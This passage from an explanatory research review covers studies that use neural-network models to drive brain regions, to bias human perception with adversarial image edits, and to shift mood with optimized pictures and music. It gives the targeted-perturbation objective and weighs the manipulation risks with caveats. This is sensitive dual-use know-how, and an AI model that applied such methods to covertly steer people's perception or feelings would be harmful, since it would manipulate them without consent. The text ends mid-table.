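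To find out, the team fitted a personal model for each of the six participants by combining the eight NSD models in the proportions that best matched that person's responses to 384 images from the first session. This took about 2 per cent as much data as fitting an NSD model. Each participant then returned to see images from their own model, the group model and other participants' models.

In the part of the FFA that the images targeted, personal images did no better than group images (p = 0.98), and their advantage over other people's images was not significant either (p = 0.10). Some face regions further along the ventral stream did respond more to the personal images, but the researchers made 25 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. A strict correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.002. The only result that would pass is that a neighbouring part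 of the FFA responded more to a person's own images than to other people's (p = 0.001). Using the personal model to choose photographs, instead of synthesizing images, brought no significant gain in any face region.

On this evidence, scanning a viewer first adds little to what a group model can do, though better personal models might change that. Chen and colleagues found that the images with the highest predicted response differed between NSD volunteers. These images featured young children for one person's face area and groups of adults for another's. But the team has not shown them to the volunteers in a scanner, so it is unknown whether tailoring images to a person produces a stronger response.

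### Sentences that excite or quiet the language network

The language network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mainly in the left half of the brain, that people use to understand and produce language. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tried to raise and lower the network's overall activity with single sentences.

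Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. The team then fitted a regression to predict the average response of the brain's language network from the internal features of GPT2-XL, a language model. They used it to score about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other collections, and kept the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). All 500 were selected from existing text rather than generated, and each set was about one in 7,000 of the sentences scored.

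Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the drive sentences raised the response by 85.7 per cent, and the suppress sentences lowered it by 97.5 per cent. Four more people read the sentences in a more traditional design, grouped into blocks by type. The effects were smaller for them, with a rise of 12.9 per cent and a fall of 56.6 per cent.

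The first pair of percentages makes the change look larger than it was. The drive sentences raised the response by 0.27 standard deviations, and the suppress sentences lowered it by 0.29. These figures imply that an ordinary sentence raised the signal by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so a modest shift could nearly double or cancel it. Across all 1,500 sentences, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.43. The researchers estimate that even a perfect model would reach only 0.62, because people differ and the scanner is noisy.

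The drive sentences are strange. One reads "Turin loves me not, nor will," whereas a typical suppress sentence is "We were sitting on the couch." To find out what made the difference, the team had several thousand other people rate the sentences. Among the 1,000 original sentences, the best single predictor was how common a sentence seemed, with rarer-seeming sentences producing stronger responses (a correlation of 0.41). Responses were also stronger for sentences to which GPT2-XL assigned low probability, and weaker for sentences that were easy to picture. Pleasant sentences produced slightly weaker responses than unpleasant ones, and how exciting a sentence was made no detectable difference.

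The language network responded most strongly to sentences that were moderately grammatical and plausible, and less strongly to perfectly normal sentences and near-nonsense. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a sentence has to resemble normal language enough for the network to process it, and that once it does, the response grows with the effort of processing.

### Stories for a single patch of cortex

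A model that predicts one number for the whole language network cannot show which topics activate which parts of the brain. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) first described a more selective method in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, in which a language model writes text to activate a chosen patch of cortex. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* drew attention to the method in 2026.

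The method uses a short verbal description of what each voxel responds to. Three people had each listened to 20 hours of stories in a scanner, and the researchers fitted an encoding model to each voxel. For a given voxel, they found the phrases of one to three words with the highest predicted response and asked GPT-4 to name what the phrases had in common, such as "food preparation". GPT-4 then wrote stories in which each paragraph matched the description of a different voxel. The same three people returned to the scanner and read the stories.

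Of the 51 target voxels, 17 in each person, 41 responded more during their own paragraph than during the others. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations, which would move a typical moment from the 50th percentile to about the 58th if a voxel's activity follows a bell curve. The monkey experiments produced average shifts of 2.7 standard deviations, but the units are not equivalent because variation in an fMRI signal includes a lot of scanner noise. The team also chose favourable voxels, taking the 17 from the 40 in each person for which two different language models agreed best. The effect tended to be stronger in voxels where the models agreed more.

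Stories written to match a description of what one region responds to often activate every region that responds to similar content. Three regions that respond to places all responded to stories written for any one of them. Antonello and colleagues then asked for stories that would drive one region and suppress the other two. In one person, this worked for two of the three regions. Place names drove the first and unappetizing foods drove the second, but directions still activated all three. In another person, it worked for all three regions. Microsoft Research writes that the method "teased the three apart", but it fully separated them in only one of the two people.

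With this method, the researchers found no text that drove one of the language network's five regions while suppressing the others. They take this as strong evidence that the regions have much the same function, though a method with such small effects could also miss subtle differences.

The stories also raised activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, an area that matters for planning and decisions. Text meant to activate specific small patches there significantly raised activity in 47 of 73 patches in one person and 21 of 128 in another. The text that worked mentioned dialogue, clock times, measurements, or one person noticing another. Activating a patch that responds to "one o'clock" is far from controlling someone's decisions.

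Antonello and colleagues also tried to produce an arbitrary checkerboard of activity in the prefrontal cortex, and the result correlated with the target at 0.67. They assembled this result from activity across a whole story, giving the most weight to the moments that best fitted the checkerboard, which makes a resemblance easier to find. As with the letters "MIT" in the monkey experiment, the pattern never appeared at one moment.

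### Unfamiliar material

These models learned from ordinary photographs or ordinary language and, as in the monkey experiments, are less reliable on anything else. For NSD-synthetic, a dataset that Alessandro Gifford and colleagues released in 2025, the eight NSD volunteers viewed 284 artificial images, including noise patterns, gratings and single words. Encoding models trained on NSD's photographs predicted the responses to these images less accurately.

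Text has the same problem. As well as searching existing sentences, Tuckute and colleagues changed random sentences step by step, using the model's gradient to choose the changes. When two people read the results, the sentences meant to drive the language network raised its response by 57 per cent, but those meant to suppress it did not lower it. Many had turned into something like lists of words, which the model had not been trained on. Antonello and colleagues likewise found that poorly generated stories, which differed from those used to build their model, were harder to predict and less effective.

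Going beyond familiar material sometimes works. The 250 drive sentences had predicted responses far above any in the training set, and they still worked in new readers, although even the odd ones came from real text collections. A designer who stays close to natural material gets more reliable control but has less chance of finding a stimulus stronger than anything in nature.

### What a stronger response means

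A synthesized image drives the face area harder mainly because it looks more like a face, and the area responds as it would to a portrait. The same is true of images that drive the areas for bodies, buildings and written words. A stronger response in the face area isn't evidence that the viewer has come to like the face, trust it or agree with whoever shows it.

The images for the amygdala are just as easy to interpret, although its role in emotion makes it sound like a more worrying target. Those that raised its activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, including broad smiles and visible teeth. Those meant to lower it showed buildings, vehicles and other outdoor structures without people. The "high" images also affected other parts of the brain. Chen and colleagues divided the brain into 378 regions and found 63 that changed significantly, and in the same direction, for both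 the evolved and the selected "high" images. Participants were asked to press a button when a picture repeated, and the experiment did not measure their mood.

In the language network, a stronger response mostly reflects a sentence that is harder to process. Sentences like "Turin loves me not, nor will" would therefore be of little use for persuasion. Persuasion presumably also involves other parts of the brain, where people's responses to single sentences were much less alike. Tuckute and colleagues estimated how well any model could predict the responses that people share, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimate was 0.56 for the language network. For the default mode network, which is active when people are absorbed in their own thoughts, it was 0.11 in the left half of the brain and 0 in the right. For a network that supports demanding mental tasks, it was 0.07 in the left half and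 0.27 in the right. These low scores leave little for a shared model to predict, although longer texts might produce more consistent responses.

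## Adversarial images that change what people see

Researchers can test whether an image changes what people see by asking them to name what is in it. This is more direct than a brain scan, because a stronger response in a brain region does not reveal what the person saw. The test images are photographs with adversarial perturbations, which are computed to make artificial neural networks misclassify the photographs. Making these images requires no brain data, so if people make the same mistakes as the networks, anyone with a suitable network could alter what others see.

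### Why a machine's mistakes might carry over

A network that correctly labels a photograph as a bear may label it a truck after a change that a casual viewer would take for noise. Researchers find such changes with a gradient search, which they can't run on a living brain. But these perturbations often work on networks they were not computed for, including ones with a different design or different training photographs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) took this as a clue that perturbations carry information about the target category and might therefore affect people too. The perturbations that work most widely also tend to look more meaningful. When other researchers altered a picture of a cat so that networks would classify it as a computer even after rotation or rescaling, the altered picture had features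 that looked like parts of a computer.

There is also a reason to expect no effect on people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial perturbations to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict a photograph's category but are brittle and make no sense to people. If many networks learn the same patterns from similar photographs, a perturbation could work on all of them without affecting human viewers.

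### Brief glimpses

Elsayed's team designed their perturbations to be as likely as possible to work on people. They computed each one to work on ten networks at once, and put a filter in front of each network that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. The perturbations were fairly large, changing colour values by up to 32 or 40 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, depending on the version of the task. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

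In one version of the task, people had to choose between two categories that were both wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane, perturbed so that networks would classify it as a dog, and be asked whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted category significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of categories (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). A perturbation that only made pictures harder to recognize would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

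In another version, the correct answer was available, and people made more mistakes on perturbed pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. They caution that perturbations this large may work partly by hiding useful detail.

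These effects depended heavily on people having little time. According to Elsayed and colleagues, people with no time limit generally still recognized the original object. Someone scrolling quickly might be more vulnerable than someone studying a photograph, but a phone screen doesn't usually follow each image with a mask that interrupts the brain's processing of it.

### Two nearly identical pictures

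Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time pressure by keeping the images on the screen until the person chose. They also used much smaller perturbations, with a maximum change of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not guide the choice.

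They ran three experiments, which differed in how they made the pair:

| Participants | The two versions | Bias towards the predicted choice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat, perturbed to be more cat-like or less cat-like to networks | 3–5 points above 50% |
| 396 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 5–7 points above 50% |
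| 389 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 5–7 points above 50% |

Each design makes up for a weakness in another. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The second mirrors the perturbation, which keeps its strength and statistics the same, but the original was more noticeable than its mirror image. The third is the most convincing because the researchers asked two questions about the same pair of images, and the answers shifted with the question. A general preference for the clearer picture could not produce that shift. The third design's weakness is that people had to answer odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

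The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was reliable even at 2 levels. At that size, people in the third experiment made the predicted choice 52 per cent of the time, as they would if the perturbation decided 4 choices in every 100 and they guessed at random on the rest. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3 per cent of the time.

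Participants were mostly unaware of the influence. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary. Participants also still saw the original object. When the team showed single pictures and asked what was in them, people made few mistakes even when the alteration was 16 levels.

When people must choose from a fixed set of labels, their answers can match a network's even if they don't see the object named. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), people could often guess which label a network had given to an adversarial image, including images that looked like television static. The reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of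 possible answers. When its experiments controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Most of those images were visibly strange, so the criticism applies less directly to Veerabadran's near-identical pairs, but it is still a good reason not to treat a slight preference for "cat" as evidence that anyone saw a cat.

In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the study's co-authors, argued that the results should make us worry more about stimuli designed to manipulate particular people. Veerabadran and colleagues are more cautious, but they too warn that an effect too weak to matter for one person can be reliable across a population. Such an effect is most plausible when people have no other reason to choose one option over another, as in the experiment. A shopper comparing two products can also consider the price, the brand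 and the products themselves, and it is unknown how much of a 2-point bias would remain.

### Making people report a different animal

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo at MIT reported far larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They recruited 119 people online and showed them photographs for 200 milliseconds each. After a short blank screen, nine buttons appeared, labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. People had unlimited time to answer.

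The researchers computed two kinds of edit. A disruptive edit should make people stop reporting the original animal, whatever they report instead. A targeted edit should make them report one chosen animal, and the program finds it by solving

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ the edit, $\epsilon$ the pixel budget and $f$ the network that guides the search. The loss $L$ is small when the network confidently gives the target label. For a disruptive edit, the program instead makes the loss for the original label as large as possible. After each step it shrinks the edit if it has gone over budget. A batch of 100 images took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

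These are the results at a budget of 30:

| Change to the photograph | Reports that left the original category | Reports of the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Edit guided by a robustified network | About 90% | About 60% |
| Edit guided by a standard network | Little effect | No effect |
| Blend with a photograph of the target animal | Not reported | No effect |
| Random noise | 13% (12% with no change) | Not applicable |
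| If people guessed at random | 89% | 11% |

The 60 per cent figure is much stronger evidence than the 90 per cent figure. If an edit had only made the animal unrecognizable, people guessing among the nine buttons would have been wrong 89 per cent of the time, but they would have picked the target animal only 11 per cent of the time.

The method also worked on pictures from the internet and social media, where 55 per cent of reports matched the target. Edits could push a picture towards two animals at once, splitting people's answers between them, though adding a third made success much less consistent. Longer viewing did not help people recover the original animal. The supplementary material, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that disruption at a budget of 20 was about as strong at 800 milliseconds as at 200.

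The results depended on how the guide network was trained, since all the guides had the same design. A robustified network has learned to resist perturbations, so it can't rely on brittle patterns. An edit has to change something more substantial to alter its output, and people are more likely to respond to that change too. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) similarly found that people classified images generated from scratch more accurately when the images came from a robustified network. Robustified networks also gave better control of neurons in monkeys.

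Guides worked well when trained against perturbations with a budget of 3 or 10, but a budget of 1 was too weak. Even with the best guide, edits had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a similar network.

### Why a small edit can be easy to see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo call these edits small because they move an image only a short distance in pixel space. Two photographs from their collection are typically about 130 apart, and an all-black image is 388 from an all-white one. An edit limited to 30 is therefore less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs.

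Pixel distance is a poor guide to appearance, however, because it ignores where the changes fall. Random noise with a length of 30 appears as grain across the whole picture. A change of the same length could instead alter a patch of 58 by 58 pixels by 30 per cent of the full brightness range, and nothing else. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that patch has enough room for drawn eyes and a snout.

The two studies measure the size of an edit differently, but the measures can be roughly converted. For a picture of this size, changing every colour value by 2 levels uses a budget of about 3, and changing each by 16 levels uses about 24. Elsayed and Mozer describe their 16-level images as more obviously manipulated, and a budget of 30 is larger still. The MIT team didn't test whether people could tell an edited photograph from the original. The budget was only 1 in the earlier test where people could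 not see the edits that affected a monkey's neurons.

None of these experiments demonstrated an edit that was both strong and invisible. So far, edits that people can't notice have shifted their choices by a few percentage points, and edits that made most people report a different animal were probably visible. With their best guide, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo needed a budget of about 9 before the effect on target reports passed 10 per cent.

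### Illusion or real image content

Researchers disagree about what the strong edits reveal. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo describe them as "wormholes", short paths through the space of possible images that take people from seeing one thing to seeing something very different. On this reading, human vision has a hidden weakness. What people see seems stable when a picture changes by 30 in a random direction or toward another photograph, but a good network can find rare directions in which it is not.

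Alternatively, the program may paint features of a bird into a photograph of a dog, so that the picture now shows a bird and people who report one are reading it correctly. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this problem. They argued that their images did fool people, since viewers with unlimited time still saw the original object. That argument doesn't apply to the MIT edits, because their effect persisted with longer viewing.

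Some of the MIT team's results favour the second reading. When the team started from pure noise instead of a photograph, 70 per cent of reports matched the target. Noise contains no animal to misperceive, so in those cases the program must have drawn something that looked like one.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this directly using small, low-resolution pictures. They collected 2,629 perturbed images that their most robust network had misclassified, and three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to name what each one showed. From these answers, the researchers judged 727 of the images "invalid", meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In 39 per cent of those, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, though three raters from the research team are a weak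 basis for exact percentages. The researchers say that these pictures clearly depict the wrong object, but they also call the same kind of image a sign of "brittleness in human visual perception".

The same technique can make people more accurate. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used robustified networks to strengthen the features of a photograph's true category, and people recognized the animals better when larger pixel changes were allowed. Standard image-enhancement tools did not help, even when they changed the pixels more. In photographs of moths, the edits enlarged the wing spots that distinguish one of the species, as an illustrator might in a field guide.

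Real image content explains the strong effects better than a hidden weakness in human vision does, though adding that content takes surprisingly little pixel change. The tiny biases in Veerabadran's experiments are better candidates for a hidden sensitivity, because people felt that they were guessing. But those perturbations may also have contained faint traces of real shapes. In a further experiment, people preferred perturbations from a type of network that tends to alter edges, and their preference correlated weakly (0.16) with the strength of those edges.

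A better test would ask people to describe the pictures in their own words and say whether anything looked altered. With only nine buttons, someone who saw a dog with a beak had to report either a dog or a bird. The answer also matters for the manipulation risk, because if strong edits work by adding visible bird features, they offer a manipulator little beyond ordinary photo editing.

### Where networks and people part ways

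Robustified networks may categorize images differently from people even if some edits succeed. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two such networks confidently placed in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

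Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so the images were not too ambiguous for people to agree on. But the networks' average had to be about 50 per cent, because they gave opposite answers and each viewer had to choose one. The match rates therefore show only that none of the four networks was reliably closer to people than the others.

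Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison by testing 17 other robustified networks that had played no part in making the images. On average, these networks agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The more robust networks did not agree with people noticeably more often.

This is compatible with the MIT results. Robust training keeps a network's answers steady when ordinary photographs change slightly, but does little to constrain its answers to images far from any photograph. The two studies also defined robustness differently, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had found that networks trained under the definition Reznik's team used were much weaker guides to changing what people see. Anyone trying to steer perception would have to test the images on people, because a network's confidence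 doesn't guarantee an effect.

People also differ in how they see the same image, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to exploit this in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They generated images of handwritten digits that lie near a network's boundary between two categories, such as 3 and 7. In an online experiment, 246 people gave 116,715 answers about nearly 20,000 of these images. Tuning networks on everyone's answers improved their predictions of what people would answer by about 20 percentage points. Further tuning on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person.

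The researchers then paired up 18 people in the laboratory. After each person had judged about 500 digits, the team generated new images meant to make one member of the pair see, say, a 3 and the other a 7. The share of images on which the two people split between the intended digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the first set. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points.

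The second gain is the better evidence of personal steering. Two people can disagree about any ambiguous digit, but predicting which of them will see the 3 requires a model of the individuals. Using brain scans to personalize images had brought no clear benefit for the main target region, whereas using a few hundred button presses brought a small but measurable one. However, the experiment used ambiguous digits made from scratch, so it doesn't show that personal tuning could make someone misread a clear photograph.

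### From naming objects to beliefs and purchases

In all of these experiments, people judged what a picture showed or resembled, usually within seconds of seeing it. None tested whether a perturbation changed how people saw other pictures afterwards, or what they believed or bought. Veerabadran and colleagues say they did not test practical consequences. They suggest that a perturbation might make a photograph of a politician look slightly more cat-like, but leave open whether it could make the politician look more trustworthy. A network would first need to predict trustworthiness from features that people also use.

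The closest result to a lasting effect comes from a training study. Talbot and colleagues taught beginners to identify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples. One group started with images enhanced to make them easier to identify, and the enhancement faded as training went on. On unaltered test images, that group's accuracy above chance was 33 to 72 per cent higher than a control group's. However, participants also saw the correct answer after each training image, and the method combined enhancement with a careful choice of examples. The study is evidence that edited images can help people learn a category, but it would be a stretch to infer that they can implant a false belief.

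The evidence that altered images can shift choices between products is stronger for visible changes than for hidden ones. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) had AI models repeatedly revise photographs of products, houses, job candidates and hotels, changing details such as lighting and background while keeping the main subject recognizable. They optimized the images to win over AI models, but the revised versions also significantly shifted people's choices in online experiments with 154 participants. The researchers stress that these changes are not adversarial perturbations. Anyone could see the difference by comparing the two photographs, although a buyer would normally see only the revised one.

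## Whether optimized images and sound can shift mood

A picture can change how people feel even when they are certain of what it shows. Psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, meaning how intense it is. They also distinguish a reaction to one picture, which may be gone when the next picture appears, from a mood, which lasts longer. Someone can rate a photograph of a puppy as delightful and remain miserable, so a high rating alone does not show that an optimized image shifted anyone's mood.

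### What ordinary films and music do

Experimenters can already change people's moods with ordinary film clips, songs, pictures and stories, which sets a high baseline for optimized media. On average, such methods change mood by about one standard deviation compared with a control group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 84th if moods follow a bell curve. Film clips are among the most effective methods, according to *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies with 6,675 participants by Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019). Bad moods are easier to produce than good ones. In another meta-analysis, *The manipulation of affect*, Joseph, Chan and colleagues (2020) found that the average effect was about twice as large for negative moods.

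*The influence of an induced negative emotional state on autobiographical memory coherence* gives a typical example, with 165 people who watched a sad, happy or neutral clip:

| Clip | Change in sadness | Change in happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | +1.44 | −1.46 |
| Happy | −0.68 | +0.50 |
| Neutral | −0.30 | No significant change |

These figures are measured in standard deviations of people's individual changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the meta-analytic average. The neutral group became slightly less sad without any attempt to improve their mood. Mood ratings can drift during an experiment, which is why a control group matters.

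It is less clear how long these moods last. *Mood effects on semantic processes* describes them as temporary and says that experimenters use repeated, fairly intense exposure because they expect the effects to build up over a session. In *Contributions of emotional state and attention to the processing of syntactic agreement*, participants rated their mood after each of four film clips. They were happier than at the start after every happy clip and sadder after every sad one. This shows that experimenters can sustain a mood while the clips continue, but not that it would last for hours afterward. A lasting change would probably require repeated exposure, which a social media feed could provide.

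### From visual cortex to the amygdala

Researchers who want to influence emotion through images often focus on the amygdala. Most of its visual input comes from the ventral stream, where Gaziv and colleagues controlled small groups of neurons. A faster route to the amygdala may also exist that bypasses the cortex. In *Fast responses to images of animate and inanimate objects*, Cleeren, Popivanov and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of this route in four monkeys and found very fast amygdala responses that differed between categories of object. If the faster route matters for emotion, a model of the ventral stream alone will miss part of what drives the amygdala.

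In *An image-computable characterization of the non-conditioned linkage of visual drive and valence*, Peter, Kim and DiCarlo (2026) studied the main route by recording from the amygdala of monkeys. The monkeys saw natural pictures that they had not been trained to associate with reward or punishment. Many recording sites responded more to some pictures than to others, and models of neurons at the top of the ventral stream predicted these preferences well.

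Some of the picture-selective neurons also coded valence, or whether something is good or bad. Earlier researchers studied this coding by teaching monkeys that one abstract image meant a drink and another meant a puff of air to the face. Peter and colleagues found that which pictures a neuron responded to most was related to whether it responded more to good or bad things. Their models could predict from a picture alone whether it would tend to activate sites that respond more to positive things or to negative ones.

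This supports part of Gaziv and colleagues' speculation that edited images could affect the amygdala through IT. If the link holds for synthesized images, a designer could try to activate the "positive" sites without activating the "negative" ones. But the finding is about prediction, and the experiments in IT showed that a model can predict neurons well but control them poorly. The finding also doesn't show that activating the "positive" sites would make a monkey feel better.

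The evidence in people is much coarser. For *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel used fMRI recordings of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. They passed every fifth frame through EmoNet, a network trained to sort scenes into 20 emotional categories, and fitted an encoding model to predict activity in each person's amygdala (about 250 voxels) from the network's features.

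The model's predictions were better than chance, but weak. They correlated with measured activity at about 0.05, compared with 0.07 for inferotemporal cortex and 0.22 for early visual areas. That accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the signal, although some of the remainder is scanner noise. Jang and Kragel also tested each model on randomly chosen parts of the same film it was trained on. Neighbouring moments of a film look alike, so predictions for a new film might be even weaker.

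They then gave the models photographs that other people had rated for valence and arousal. The predicted amygdala response rose with valence overall, but not with arousal. But among unpleasant pictures, the most unpleasant ones had the highest predicted response, while among neutral and pleasant pictures, the most pleasant ones did. A search for images that increase amygdala activity could therefore produce very unpleasant or very pleasant ones.

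Other results suggest that targeting the amygdala is a poor way to control emotion. Fine visual detail raised the predicted amygdala response about as consistently as pleasantness did. The model of early visual cortex tracked valence more strongly than the amygdala model did, and it also tracked arousal.

Jang and Kragel used an image generator and an evolutionary search to make pictures meant to activate the whole amygdala or one of four subregions. For three of the four subregions, the model predicted significantly more activity in response to pictures made for that subregion than to pictures made for other regions. No one viewed these pictures. The NeuroVolve team did show people its amygdala images, but did not measure their mood.

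### Predicting feelings without brain data

Finding pleasant pictures may not require a model of the amygdala. In *Biologically Inspired Deep Neural Network Models for Visual Emotion Processing*, a network's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with people's valence ratings of 1,182 emotional photographs, and at about 0.7 with their arousal ratings. Bownds (2025) quotes the abstract of a survey, *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, which found that purely perceptual models, which capture how images look but not what they mean to someone, can explain most of the explainable variation in average ratings of valence, arousal and beauty.

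Average ratings don't show how people differ, and they measure reactions to pictures, not moods. A company could still use such a network to rank millions of images by likely emotional appeal without scanning anyone.

AI could probably generate images that shift mood. In *Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 28 people as they viewed 60 photographs and 60 matching AI-generated images. Each set contained equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. A program trained on visual-cortex responses to the photographs could identify the emotional category of the AI-generated images from the responses to them, and training on the AI-generated images worked for the photographs too. The results are preliminary, and the team designed the AI-generated images to match the photographs, not to be more moving.

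### MindPilot: images guided by the viewer's ratings

The most direct attempt to steer people's feelings with optimized images is the emotion task in Li and colleagues' MindPilot system. Ten volunteers, with an average age of 21, saw each picture for two seconds, then rated how it made them feel from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). The program used the ratings so far to select the next image from a pool of 127 emotional images or generate a new one.

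Its main component is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the score of an untried picture from the scores of similar ones. It acts as a surrogate, standing in for the viewer between ratings:

$$\hat{f}(z) = k(z)^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$$

Here $z$ is the new picture's CLIP description, a list of numbers as in BrainACTIV, and $y$ contains the scores so far. The list $k(z)$ gives the new picture's similarity to each scored picture, $K$ gives the scored pictures' similarities to one another, and $\lambda$ allows for noise.

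Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer has rated two unrelated pictures at 0.8 and 0.2, and that $\lambda$ is 0.1. A new picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. Its estimated score is $(0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2)/1.1$, or about 0.67. If the similarities were swapped, the estimated score would be about 0.24.

The program follows the gradient of this estimate to a new $z$, and a diffusion model generates the corresponding picture. The full method also includes a genetic search and adds unseen pictures from the pool to avoid getting stuck.

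Over ten steps, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60, but Li and colleagues report no control sequence for this task, such as random pictures or a search for low ratings. Participants also knew the goals of the study, which may have influenced their answers. Ratings can also drift on their own, as they did in the neutral film group. The reported correlation of 0.714 between the program's estimates and the ratings comes from one participant.

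Even with a control, the result would be weak evidence of a change in mood. A program that learns which pictures someone likes will show that person more of them, and the ratings will rise. If the first picture is a graveyard and the last is a beach, a higher rating may mean only that the viewer prefers beaches. To detect a change in mood, the researchers would have had to ask participants how they felt in general before the sequence, just after it and some time later. They would also have needed a comparison group that saw equally pleasant pictures chosen without optimization.

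EEG guided the choice of pictures only in a separate test, in which each participant memorized a target picture for a minute and then viewed other pictures for five seconds each. The program searched for pictures that brought the EEG closer to a target response. Participants also rated how similar each picture was to the one they remembered, and these ratings rose over the ten steps.

Li and colleagues correlated the EEG scores with the similarity ratings for only six of the ten people. They excluded the other four because of poor recordings but gave no numerical threshold, so it is hard to judge how much the exclusions affected the result. In an experiment on matching a target image, EEG guidance scored 0.71 for similarity to the target, compared with 0.57 for random guidance. This is some evidence that EEG features can help find a picture with particular content, but not that they can help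 make someone happier.

The emotion task is therefore a small example of behavioural optimization. It uses the kind of feedback a streaming service gets when a user rates a song.

### Music that adapts to brain signals

Music suits a closed loop better than pictures do, because it plays for minutes and EEG can record throughout without interrupting the listener. *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early system that feeds a person's emotional state back to them through music. *Music in the loop* (Sayal, Direito and colleagues, 2025) found only 15 studies that combined music with live feedback from the brain, and no agreement on how to measure success.

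In many of these systems, listeners try to steer themselves. In one study in the review, older people with depression were asked to make music louder and faster by changing their own brain activity. In *Music-to My Brain*, people learn to control an EEG marker of activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, and music they enjoy becomes more rewarding as they improve.

Other systems choose or change the music for the listener. Sayal and colleagues describe an experiment in which pianists adjusted live performances according to activity in the listener's left amygdala. The live music produced more amygdala activity than recordings did, but it also sounded very different, so the feedback may not have caused the extra activity.

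*A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) is the best test so far of whether using brain data can make music more moving. The researchers tried to increase "chills", the goosebumps or shivers that sometimes accompany intense musical pleasure. Twenty-four people listened to 90-second excerpts of three songs that had given them chills before and three that another participant had chosen, while earphones recorded EEG from inside their ears.

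For each person, the team fitted one model to predict pleasure from a song's sound and another to tell the person's own songs from the other participant's using EEG. The EEG model was right 73.6 per cent of the time on test data. But people's own songs were also more familiar to them. The training and test data also came from the same six songs, cut into short windows that could overlap. The model may have learned to detect familiarity, or particular songs, as well as pleasure.

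The sound model then ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts. Each person heard four playlists, two meant to increase pleasure and two meant to reduce it. In one of each pair, the system used the EEG after every song to update the ranking. Each playlist began with a song from the middle of the ranking as a baseline, followed by six chosen songs. These are the averages for the 20 people whom the researchers included in the analysis:

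| Playlist | Chills | Pleasure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase pleasure, with EEG | 10.5 | 69 |
| Increase pleasure, without EEG | 9.5 | 60 |
| Reduce pleasure, without EEG | 6.3 | 51 |
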